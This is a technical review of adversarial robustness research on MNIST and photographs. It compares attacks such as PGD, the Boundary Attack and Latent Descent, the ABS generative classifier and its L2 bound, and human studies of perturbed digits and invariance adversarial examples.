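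Another attack provides further evidence that the L2 accuracy Mądry and colleagues reported was too high. The attack, described in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019), follows the gradient but continually adjusts the size of the perturbation, reducing it by 5% if the image already fools the network and increasing it by 5% if not. At an L2 budget of 1.5, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method had 67.3% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for one that Rony and colleagues trained on their own attack.

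### Interpolations

Tsipras and colleagues also blended original images with their altered versions. If $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD found, the blend is

$$x_t = x+t\,\delta,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

which is the original at $t=0$ and the finished adversarial example at $t=1$. They describe the resulting sequences as smooth and perceptually plausible, and compare them with those from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. This is also a min-max problem, like adversarial training, and they conjecture that the similarity is not a coincidence.

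For digits, however, the blends show little that the finished images don't. A straight blend of any two images is smooth, whether or not a network produced one of them. A new bar with a brightness of 0.88 in the finished image has a brightness of 0.44 halfway through the blend. It fades in without moving or growing like a pen stroke. The important question is whether the finished image looks like another digit. The published interpolations have no class labels, and their caption does not name a dataset, so they are weak evidence about MNIST.

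### What people saw

Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Mądry and colleagues report asking people to label their altered digits, so their statements about what people would see are their own judgements. Authors who know the original digit and the network's answer may recognize the new digit more easily than someone who knows neither.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, asked people about perturbed digits, but they used a different kind of robust network, trained with a penalty on the squared L2 norm of an input gradient. This method is loosely related to L2 adversarial training. Their attack changed one or two pixels at a time until the network classified the image as a chosen wrong digit.

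Eleven people took part in the pilot study, which covered MNIST and photographs of house numbers. They did not see the original labels. For each image, they entered the two digits they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely give, or marked that no digit was plausible. A model's mistake counted as reasonable if a person named the attack's target or marked the image as unrecognisable. These are the MNIST results.

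| Network | Person's first choice was the target | Mistake counted as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% |

People saw the target digit more often in images from the network with the gradient penalty, but only in about one image in six. The percentages are consistent with one answer out of 50 for the ordinary network and nine out of 55 for the one with the penalty, so the sample was probably very small. The second column is harder to interpret because an unrecognisable smudge also counts as a reasonable mistake. The difference between the corresponding rates of unreasonable mistakes had a p-value of 0.07.

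The comparison also didn't control how much the attack changed each image. The attack continued until it reached its target, so it may have made larger changes when the network was harder to fool. Larger changes could make the new digit more convincing even if the network's gradient were no more meaningful. Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same perturbation budget for every network. Still, participants' comments suggest that the images differed in kind. They called many of the images from the network with the gradient penalty "actually fairly convincing", while the others seemed to rely on spurious noise.

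Ross and Doshi-Velez left adversarially trained networks out of the human study, but they displayed the gradients of one and found them only slightly easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, possibly because Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with single sign steps instead of PGD. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a network trained this way classified 99.9% of sign-step images correctly but none of the PGD images. Ross and Doshi-Velez's network may therefore have lacked the robustness that goes with clearer gradients.

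The most direct human test of large perturbations from adversarially trained models used photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed Restricted ImageNet images using an ordinary network and networks adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the images to 119 people online for 0.2 seconds each and asked them to choose one of nine animals. About 90% of answers differed from the original animal when the perturbations had a budget of 30 and came from the network trained at a budget of 3. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

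Gaziv and colleagues also perturbed photographs towards particular animals. People chose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. As a control, the researchers moved each photograph towards a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, and this did not raise the rate at which people chose the target. So on photographs, a large budget alone doesn't explain the effect, and following the robust network's gradient must have produced changes that matter to people. Spread evenly across all pixel values, the budget of 30 on these photographs would change each value by 0.08, compared with 0.14 for a budget of 4 on MNIST.

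People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to change their answers at the same rate. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at a budget of 3. Gaziv and colleagues report that L-infinity-trained networks were significantly less effective than L2-trained ones for targeted changes. When they changed only the norm of the attack, they judged the effects comparable by eye, with slightly cleaner images under L2. The training norm therefore seems to matter more than the attack norm for these photographs.

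## The smallest perturbations, and a classifier that generates each digit

An attack that continues after a network's answer has changed can use the rest of its budget to make the image look like another digit. Schott and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that alters the answer. They concluded that, for Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network, these changes "make little to no sense to humans", which seems to contradict the pictures from Tsipras and colleagues. They also built a classifier called ABS, which redraws the image as each of the ten digits. The images that fool ABS look much more like other digits.

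No attack is certain to find the smallest perturbation, so Schott and colleagues ran up to eleven attacks per norm and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Some attacks used the network's gradients, some estimated gradients by changing pixels and observing the output, some transferred perturbations from another network, and some used only the predicted class. The main score is the median size of these perturbations over the test images. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as 0, and an image on which every attack fails counts as infinite, so the median is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%.

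### Attacks that use only the classifier's answer

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack, which here starts from random noise, follows the boundary between wrong and right answers towards the original digit. In each round it takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the classifier's answer is still wrong, the attack moves slightly closer to the original and checks again.

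The attack adjusts its step sizes. If about half of the sideways steps leave the image misclassified, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is suitable. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. It ends when it can no longer move closer to the original image. On an ordinary MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues found perturbations with a median L2 norm of about 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients.

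The Pointwise Attack turns random pixels black or white until the classifier makes a mistake. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly and restores each one if the classifier would still be wrong afterward. When it stops, restoring any single remaining pixel would bring back the right answer. A smaller set of changed pixels might still exist, so Schott and colleagues repeated the attack ten times.

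### The smallest perturbations in three norms

The table gives the medians, with accuracy in brackets at fixed budgets of 1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L-infinity and 12 pixels in L0. The two binarised classifiers round every pixel first. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
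| Binarised network | 98.5% | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 (53%) | 0.19 (22%) | 10 (34%) |
| L-infinity-trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| Binarised ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

In L2, the L-infinity-trained network is only slightly more robust than the ordinary one. The median perturbation was 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, 1.9 with the Pointwise Attack, and 3.4 with the best attack that used real or estimated gradients. Without the first two attacks, which are decision-based, this network would have looked more robust than ABS. Mądry and colleagues had reported an L2 median above 5, which Schott and colleagues attribute to the lack of decision-based attacks.

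In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches. Their attack starts from a real image that the network classifies differently and follows the boundary towards the original. It chooses each step using gradients, which are most likely to be informative close to the boundary. For the L-infinity-trained network, the attack found a median L2 perturbation of 1.15, below the earlier estimate of 1.4 and about the same as the 1.1 for an ordinary network. In the same tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack gave 3.24 for the L-infinity-trained network.

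The L-infinity-trained network is the weakest of the six in L0. Even setting random pixels to black or white fooled it after a median of 13.5 changes, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. This weakness probably comes partly from its training, which never changed a pixel by more than 0.3, and partly from its threshold filters, which respond to an isolated white dot as strongly as to a pixel of a stroke.

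Under L-infinity perturbations, the L-infinity-trained network is the most accurate at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy drops quickly beyond its training budget, and at 0.35 the binarised ABS is well ahead. Both have a median of 0.34, but the binarised ABS reaches it without adversarial training.

Rounding weakens robustness in L2, because an attacker can flip a black pixel by raising it only to 0.5, which adds a quarter as much to the squared L2 distance as raising it to 1. Schott and colleagues trimmed their perturbations accordingly, which helps to explain why the median L2 perturbation is 1.3 for the binarised ABS and 2.3 for the plain version.

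They report that ABS beats all the other models in L2 "by a large margin", but the comparison did not include a network trained against L2 attacks. Such networks come close. Croce and Hein trained one, and the smallest L2 perturbations they found for it averaged 2.24. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* lists 81.4% accuracy for an L2-trained network under the Boundary Attack at a budget of 2, compared with 83% for ABS under the same attack at a budget of 1.5. It treats the ABS figures as upper bounds. ABS is therefore more unusual for what its adversarial examples look like than for the size of the perturbations needed to fool it.

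### How ABS classifies a digit

ABS stands for analysis by synthesis. An ordinary network learns to compute the probability of each digit given the image. ABS learns how probable the image is given each digit, then picks the digit for which the image is most probable. By Bayes' rule, both methods pick the same digit if all ten digits are equally common and both kinds of probability are exact.

ABS estimates these probabilities with variational autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short code (here eight numbers), and a decoder network, which redraws the image from that code. Training a variational autoencoder rewards accurate redrawing and penalises codes far from zero, so that most codes near zero produce plausible images. Schott and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each digit, so the decoder for 3s has learned to draw only 3s.

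To classify a new image, ABS follows these steps.

1. It discards the encoders, since an encoder is itself a network that an attacker could fool.
2. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one whose drawing fits the image best.
3. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
4. It scores each digit by how well the final drawing matches the image and how ordinary the code is.
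5. It chooses the digit with the highest score.

Write $G_c(z)$ for the drawing that the decoder for digit $c$ makes from code $z$. Up to a constant, the score is

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-\frac12\|z\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates. For a clean digit, the first term dominates. ABS therefore mostly asks which decoder can draw something closest to the image in L2 distance.

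### Why the smallest changes fall between two digits

Suppose the decoder for 3s reproduces a given 3 exactly, and the closest 8 that the decoder for 8s can generate has 20 more white pixels, which close the gaps on the left. An attacker raises those 20 pixels to brightness $b$. Ignoring the penalty on codes, the squared distance is $20b^2$ to the generated 3 and $20(1-b)^2$ to the generated 8, so the classification changes from 3 to 8 when $b$ passes 0.5. At that point the perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.2, and the image shows a 3 with half-bright strokes where an 8 would have white ones.

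Speckle on the rest of the image doesn't help the attacker, because it increases the squared distance to both drawings equally and so doesn't change which is closer. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer moves the image in the direction from the 3 to the 8, adding the strokes that only the 8 has and removing any that only the 3 has. But in an ordinary network, a small amount of speckle can change the answer while leaving the strokes almost untouched.

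This picture is less simple with real decoders, because the best drawing of a 3 may change as the attacker alters the image. But Schott and colleagues used the same geometry to design an attack on ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the best drawing for the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards it, and repeats until the answer changes. Then it searches the line back to the original image for the smallest perturbation that still changes the answer. Its median perturbation was 2.7, close to the Boundary Attack's 2.6. DeepFool, which approximates the boundaries between digits as flat surfaces, gave 2.4 with estimated gradients.

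Like ABS, the nearest-neighbour classifier compares L2 distances, and some of its smallest perturbations also produce images that lie between two digits. Its median perturbation is smaller than that of ABS, perhaps because it can only compare the image with stored examples, while a decoder can adjust the digit it generates to a new handwriting style.

### The L2 lower bound

ABS's structure also lets us prove a lower bound on its robustness. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that moving an image by an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ changes its distance to any fixed drawing by at most $\epsilon$.

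Let $r$ be the distance from the clean image to the best drawing of the correct digit, and let $d_c$ be the distance to the closest drawing that the decoder for another digit $c$ can make. After the perturbation, the correct drawing is at most $r+\epsilon$ away and every drawing of the other digit is at least $d_c-\epsilon$ away. Without the penalty on codes, the answer cannot change to $c$ while $\epsilon$ is below $(d_c-r)/2$. With the penalty, the guaranteed distance is

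$$\epsilon_c=\frac{d_c-r}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\|z^*\|_2^2}{2(d_c+r)},$$

where $z^*$ is the code of the correct drawing. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the correct digit needs an unusual code and the rival does not. The bound for the image is the smallest of these distances over the nine wrong digits, or zero if that is negative.

The mean bound over the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for the binarised version. Schott and colleagues cite a mean guarantee of 0.48 for an earlier method with 99% accuracy. The corresponding argument for L-infinity gave ABS a median bound of only 0.06.

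A distance of 0.69 is less than one complete pixel flip, and much less than the median of 2.3 that the attacks found. Part of the gap arises because the proof assumes the worst case for both distances at once, while usually no single perturbation moves the image directly away from one drawing and directly towards the other. The attacks may also have missed smaller perturbations.

The bound is not quite guaranteed, because calculating it requires finding the closest drawing that each wrong decoder can make. If the numerical search misses that drawing, the calculated bound is too high. Schott and colleagues consider their estimate tight because the search covers only eight dimensions and starts from thousands of random codes. Repeating the search with different random seeds gave an error of only 0.005, but the repetitions could all have missed the same drawing.

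### The published adversarial examples

Schott and colleagues' main figure takes one random digit from each class and shows the smallest L2 perturbation that any attack found for each model. The changes are almost imperceptible for the ordinary and binarised networks. For the L-infinity-trained network, they are clearly visible but don't form recognisable parts of digits. Many of the ABS images look like something between the original digit and the one it was misclassified as. Further figures sample the easiest, middle and hardest images to attack, which makes the selection unusually fair, though the researchers themselves judged whether the changes looked meaningful.

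The pixel thresholds may explain why a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.4 is easy to see when one of 1.1 is not. Raising five background pixels to 0.6 takes an L2 norm of 1.34, and each pixel then stands out as a grey dot, though the dots don't form a stroke. An attack on the ordinary network can spread a similar norm over hundreds of pixels, changing each one only slightly.

The perturbations in the picture also differ in size. Spread over the 20 pixels of the earlier example, a perturbation with a norm of 1.4 would give a stroke with a brightness of only 0.31, while one of 2.3 would give 0.51. Even if both models' perturbations consisted entirely of strokes, people would find the larger one more convincing. But size can't be the main reason the L-infinity-trained network's changes look meaningless, since people can see them well enough to tell that they don't form strokes.

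### Noise images that a network confidently calls a 1

Schott and colleagues also tested images far from any digit. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the model classified the image as a "1" with a probability of at least 90%. The resulting images were unrecognisable for the ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks. ABS did not classify unrecognisable images with high confidence.

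Adversarial training doesn't prevent this failure because it only uses images close to the training digits. Uniform random noise is an L2 distance of about 16 from any purely black and white image, far outside the usual perturbation budgets, so the loss doesn't measure whether the classifier's output on such noise is right.

ABS has an explicit safeguard. To turn scores into probabilities, it computes

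$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta}{\sum_k \big(e^{\alpha\ell_k(x)}+\eta\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ scales the scores and $\eta$ is a small constant. If no decoder can draw the image well, every exponential is tiny compared with $\eta$, and each digit gets a probability close to 10%. If only one digit's exponential matters, it must be 80 times as large as $\eta$ for a confidence of 90%. The constant never changes which digit comes first, so it has no effect on the median perturbation sizes.

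The same formula did not help ordinary networks, which can give large scores to noise. It helps ABS because each digit's score measures how well the whole image matches a drawing of that digit, so a pattern that no decoder can draw lowers every score.

### Reconciling the two kinds of picture

The experiments behind the two sets of pictures differed in several ways.

| | Schott and colleagues | Tsipras and colleagues |
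|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | L-infinity only | L-infinity and L2 |
| Attack | Best of many, including decision-based | PGD |
| Aim | Smallest change that alters the answer | Highest loss within the budget |
| L2 size | Median 1.4 for the L-infinity-trained network | Budget of 4 |

A budget of 4 allows eight times the squared change of a perturbation of 1.4, which leaves much more room to alter strokes.

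The attacks can also change different parts of the image. Against an L-infinity-trained network, PGD probably changes mostly the existing strokes, because the network's thresholds block the gradients from background pixels. The Boundary Attack can find a smaller perturbation by pushing a few background pixels across the thresholds, and it stops when it can't shrink the perturbation any further. The same network can therefore have small, meaningless adversarial examples and large ones that resemble digits.

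The smallest perturbations are better evidence than large ones of what first fools a network, but they show little about which directions increase its loss most over longer distances.

Neither study settles the question for L2 training. Schott and colleagues did not include L2-trained networks, and Tsipras and colleagues showed only large perturbations for theirs. A direct test would be to find the smallest perturbations that fool an L2-trained network, using several kinds of attack, scale them to the same norm as those for ABS, and ask people which digits they see.

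### Controversial stimuli and human ratings

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared the judgements of L-infinity-trained, L2-trained and ABS models with those of people. They used a different kind of image, the controversial stimulus, on which two models confidently disagree. At least one model must be wrong whatever people see, so the method doesn't need to assume that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

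To make an image that model A calls a 3 and model B calls a 7, the researchers started from uniform noise and raised the smallest of four numbers:

$$\min\{p_A(3),\;1-p_A(7),\;p_B(7),\;1-p_B(3)\}.$$

The score is high only if each model detects its own target and not the other's. Each model gave every digit a separate probability, and these did not have to add up to 1, so a model could detect several digits or none. The researchers estimated gradients by changing pixels, at first by up to the full range from black to white. Changes that large can cross the pixel thresholds, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

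The nine MNIST models form 36 pairs. Golan and colleagues chose 20 controversial images for each pair and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people saw all 820 images online and rated how likely each digit was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and one person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

| Model | All images | Controversial images | Test digits |
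|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, judged by redrawing | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian density estimate | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| L2-trained network, budget 2 | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Convolutional network, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
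| L-infinity-trained network, budget 0.3 | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Convolutional network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

ABS predicted people's ratings best overall. The Gaussian density estimate, which scores an image by its L2 distances to the training digits of each class, came second on the controversial images despite a test error of 3.2%. L2 distance to real or generated digits therefore seems to predict fairly well what people see on MNIST.

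L2 training brought a network's judgments noticeably closer to people's, while L-infinity training barely did. When the researchers generated images to make two ordinary networks disagree, the images were meaningless to people. When one of the two was the L2-trained network, the images contained traces of digits, and people tended to see the digit that this network reported. This supports the view that the L2-trained network's gradients contain parts of digits, even when the starting image contains none.

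But the traces did not amount to human-like recognition. When the researchers paired ABS with any network that only learns to tell digits apart, L2-trained or not, the resulting image nearly always looked like the digit ABS classified it as. For ABS to classify an image as a 7, it had to resemble a drawing of a 7, but the other network could classify the same image as a 3 because of details that meant nothing to people. Some of the L2-trained network's mistakes are therefore still meaningless to people, at least on images this far from the training set.

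Golan and colleagues tested other explanations for ABS's lead. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten ordinary networks, one per digit, did no better than a single ordinary network. ABS also stayed ahead when the search started from real 3s, 7s and 8s instead of noise. That test is closer to an adversarial attack, although the search could change the images by any amount.

The overall ranking depends on the mix of images. On the 100 test digits, ABS agreed with people less than any of the networks that learn only to tell digits apart did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. Golan and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model, so some differences may come from chance in training. Researchers still use the method. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announced in August that Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte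 had reviewed it in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*.

### A stronger attack on ABS

ABS is hard to attack with gradients because it classifies an image by running an optimisation to find the best code, rather than by a single pass through a network. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, treated the search as a sequence of states and traced it backwards to compute how each pixel affects the result. They report that this breaks ABS more effectively than earlier attacks.

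The median of 2.3 is therefore probably too high, as 1.4 was for the L-infinity-trained network. The lower bound still holds if the search behind it found the closest drawings. A better attack may also change what the smallest perturbations look like. The geometric argument assumes that ABS always finds the best drawing of each digit. An attacker who can make ABS miss the best drawing of the correct digit might fool it without adding strokes of another digit.

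### Generative classifiers on photographs

ABS did not scale easily. In a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, it classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Later researchers replaced its autoencoders with more powerful generative models, which raised accuracy but lost the robustness.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) used flow models, which use a reversible transformation to compute an image's exact probability. The best models reached 99.3% clean accuracy on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. The models could also reject an image as too improbable to be real. The paper describes its MNIST models as robust because a Boundary Attack designed to avoid rejection never succeeded within an L2 budget of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded within a budget of 0.13.

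The MNIST result is weaker than it sounds, because the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the classifier on every image and only the rejection step caught the altered images. The standard Boundary Attack, which was not designed to avoid rejection, still escaped it on 36% to 43% of images. The modified version probably did worse because it had to start from a real image of another digit and pass through blends of the two images, which the models rejected as improbable. On CIFAR-10, the models assigned such blends higher probability than real photographs.

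Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can be easy to fool. In their setup, almost all examples of one class lie in a thin shell around a ball, and very few lie inside it. In many dimensions, the shell has far more volume than the ball, so a model that spreads this class evenly over both gives the ball almost no probability and assigns points there to the other class. The model is wrong about very few real examples, so it matches the data closely. But an attacker can move nearly any example from the shell into the ball with a small step, and the model will give the result a higher probability than before.

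In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tried a model that learns to generate images by gradually removing noise. It classified 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost as many as a comparable ordinary network. PGD fooled it on all 216 attacked images, at both an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. This model did rate blends of two photographs as less probable than the photographs themselves, so the problem Fetaya and colleagues found could not be the whole explanation.

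Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why ABS works better on MNIST. The first is that L2 distance is a useful measure of similarity between digits but matches human perception poorly on photographs. The second is that the short code may help, because with only eight numbers the decoder for 3s cannot draw much besides 3s. Their own model's code has as many dimensions as the image. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, describes a related problem in which generators that are too powerful reconstruct images outside their intended domain. If the decoder for 3s could also draw an 8, comparing the drawings would no longer tell the two digits apart.

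*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) uses adversarial training to build a generative classifier, which learns a separate, unnormalised density for each class. It was about as accurate as an ordinary adversarially trained classifier on clean images and under small perturbations, and much more accurate when perturbations were larger than those used in training. When Yin used it to change images towards another class, the results also resembled the training data more closely than the ordinary classifier's did. This suggests that modelling what each class looks like can help adversarial training, even where a generative model trained without it fails.

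## Changes that people see and robust models ignore

If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, adversarial training teaches the network to keep classifying the image as a 3, and that mistake counts as a success when robust accuracy is measured. How much this matters depends on how often perturbations within the budgets researchers use change the digit people see.

### People's answers within small norms

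Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each person saw 25 images, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw original images. A second group saw adversarial examples that fooled an L-infinity-trained network by Mądry and colleagues but were not meant to mislead people. A third group saw images altered to mislead both people and the network, at a similar distance from the originals.

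Only the L0 study used MNIST. For the second group, an automated attack altered 4.9% of the pixels on average and fooled the network on 68 of 75 digits. For the third group, a member of the team edited the 75 digits by hand, checking the network's answer along the way, and changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs altered by fixed distances. The table shows how often people named the original class.

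| Images and limit | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits (4.19) as about the originals (4.47), so most probably saw a clear digit of another class. On the photographs, confidence fell from over 4 to about 3, which suggests that many of the images had become hard to recognise. The distances were also large for CIFAR-10. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the budget of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used for training. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no published limit for imperceptible L2 changes.

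The MNIST result shows that changing 35 well-chosen pixels can turn one digit into another. It doesn't show that robust networks ignore such changes, because the editor aimed for images that the network also stopped classifying as the original digit. If the network classified an edited image as the same new digit that people saw, its classification was correct.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

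Jacobsen and colleagues looked for changes to an image that alter how people classify it but not how the network does, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same a year later. The two papers have the same five authors and share most of their experiments.

Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer for an image $x$ and $O(x)$ its human label, and suppose that both equal $y$ for the original. An altered image $x^*$ within the budget can then expose two kinds of error:

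$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x^*)\ne y,\; O(x^*)=y \qquad\qquad \text{invariance: } f(x^*)=y,\; O(x^*)\ne y.$$

An ordinary adversarial example exposes the first kind. Tramèr and colleagues call an image of the second kind an invariance adversarial example if people still see a digit in it. The definition also includes the budget, because without it an attacker could take any unaltered 5 that the network misreads as a 3 and present it as an altered 3.

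A classifier can completely avoid one of the two kinds of error and still make the other. For example, a classifier that answers 3 for every image is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no perturbation changes its answer, but it is wrong about every 3 that someone redraws as another digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a classifier must decide which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point has 500 coordinates. Their classifier measures distance from the centre but leaves out ten coordinates, and still gets almost every test point right. In an invariance attack, which works only on inner points, the attacker changes just those ten coordinates to move a point to the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer stays the same. In a sensitivity attack, which works only on outer points, the attacker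 shrinks the other 490 coordinates and enlarges the ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the answer changes. Testing with only one of these attacks would miss the errors on one of the spheres.

### Why no single budget avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, starting from any image, every image with the same label is closer than every image with a different label. Pixel norms are not aligned in this sense. For an image $x$ with label $y$, define the smallest change that turns it into another digit as

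$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\text{ is a digit other than } y\}.$$

The 3 that becomes a 5 at an L2 distance of 4.5 has an $\epsilon^*$ of at most 4.5. A haze of 0.3 over the same 3 moves it 8.4 away, but the digit is often still readable. Training with an L2 budget of 4 doesn't cover the hazy 3, so the network may misclassify it. A budget of 8.4 covers both the hazy 3 and the 5, so the network is trained to label both as 3. Budgets between 4.5 and 8.4 have both problems, since they include the 5 but not the hazy 3.

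This argument is much stronger against large budgets than against small ones. With a budget above $\epsilon^*$, training rewards a wrong answer, and a network that meets the objective on that image must make the error. Training with a budget below $\epsilon^*$ doesn't guarantee the right answer on harmless changes larger than the budget, but a network might still get them right, for example by rounding its input.

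Since $\epsilon^*$ varies from image to image, one budget for the whole dataset will be too large for some digits and too small for others. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate limit for each image, but point out that setting it would require either an automatic method or asking people about every image.

Replacing the norm with a better distance is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a distance, one example of each digit would be enough to classify any digit image, because the nearest of the ten examples would always have the right label. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that is imperfect but much better than a pixel norm.

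### How the attack redraws a digit

To find small changes that alter the human label, the attack borrows strokes from real digits. The L0 version works as follows.

1. It takes a test digit, such as an 8, and the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that are least typical of their class.
2. It rotates those images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. It keeps the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
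3. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and groups them into clusters.
4. It copies every possible combination of clusters onto the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. It uses a generative network to estimate how likely each candidate is as an example of the new digit, which saves people from having to inspect them all.

In Tramèr and colleagues' example, the closest match to an 8 is a 3, and copying just one of the three clusters turns the 8 into a 3. Copying another cluster as well still produces a 3 but changes more pixels than necessary. Choosing among the clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differ from the originals in a median of 25 pixels.

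The L-infinity version doesn't need clusters, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. It uses a target digit that tends to give convincing results (a 7 or a 4 for every 1, for instance) and moves each pixel towards that digit by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Black pixels where only the target has a stroke rise to 0.3 or 0.4, and white pixels where only the original has one fall to 0.7 or 0.6. At the larger limit, the old and new strokes are nearly the same grey, so a person can more easily see the new digit.

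Rounding at 0.5 would undo all of these changes to black and white pixels. The lower threshold in the L-infinity-trained network would also remove new strokes at 0.3. Jacobsen and colleagues show an image of a 1 and an image of a 4 that look very different to people but become identical after rounding.

Neither version of the attack uses the network under test, so one set of images labelled by people can test every model. Collecting new labels for each model would be expensive.

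Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested the L-infinity-trained network by moving pixels by up to 0.3 towards another digit. They counted it as a mistake when the network changed its answer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues count it as a mistake when the network keeps its answer but people see the new digit. Someone has to look at each image to judge which is right, because the size of the perturbation isn't enough to tell.

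### What forty people saw

Tramèr and colleagues showed the images to 40 people. Each person labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered images. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original. People labelled the 100 unaltered digits reliably. Agreement was complete on 98 and over 90% on the other two. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the norm limit.

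| Altered images | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The published list of success rates also includes 26%, apparently for hand-made images at 0.3. If so, even a person choosing the changes could rarely redraw a digit at 0.3, but usually could at 0.4.

Some of these figures probably don't follow the 70% rule. For the L0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. They also report that only 14 L-infinity images at 0.3 passed the 70% rule. The figures of 55% and 21% therefore seem to count every image whose most common label was new, however many people disagreed. The 37% may have been counted the same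 way.

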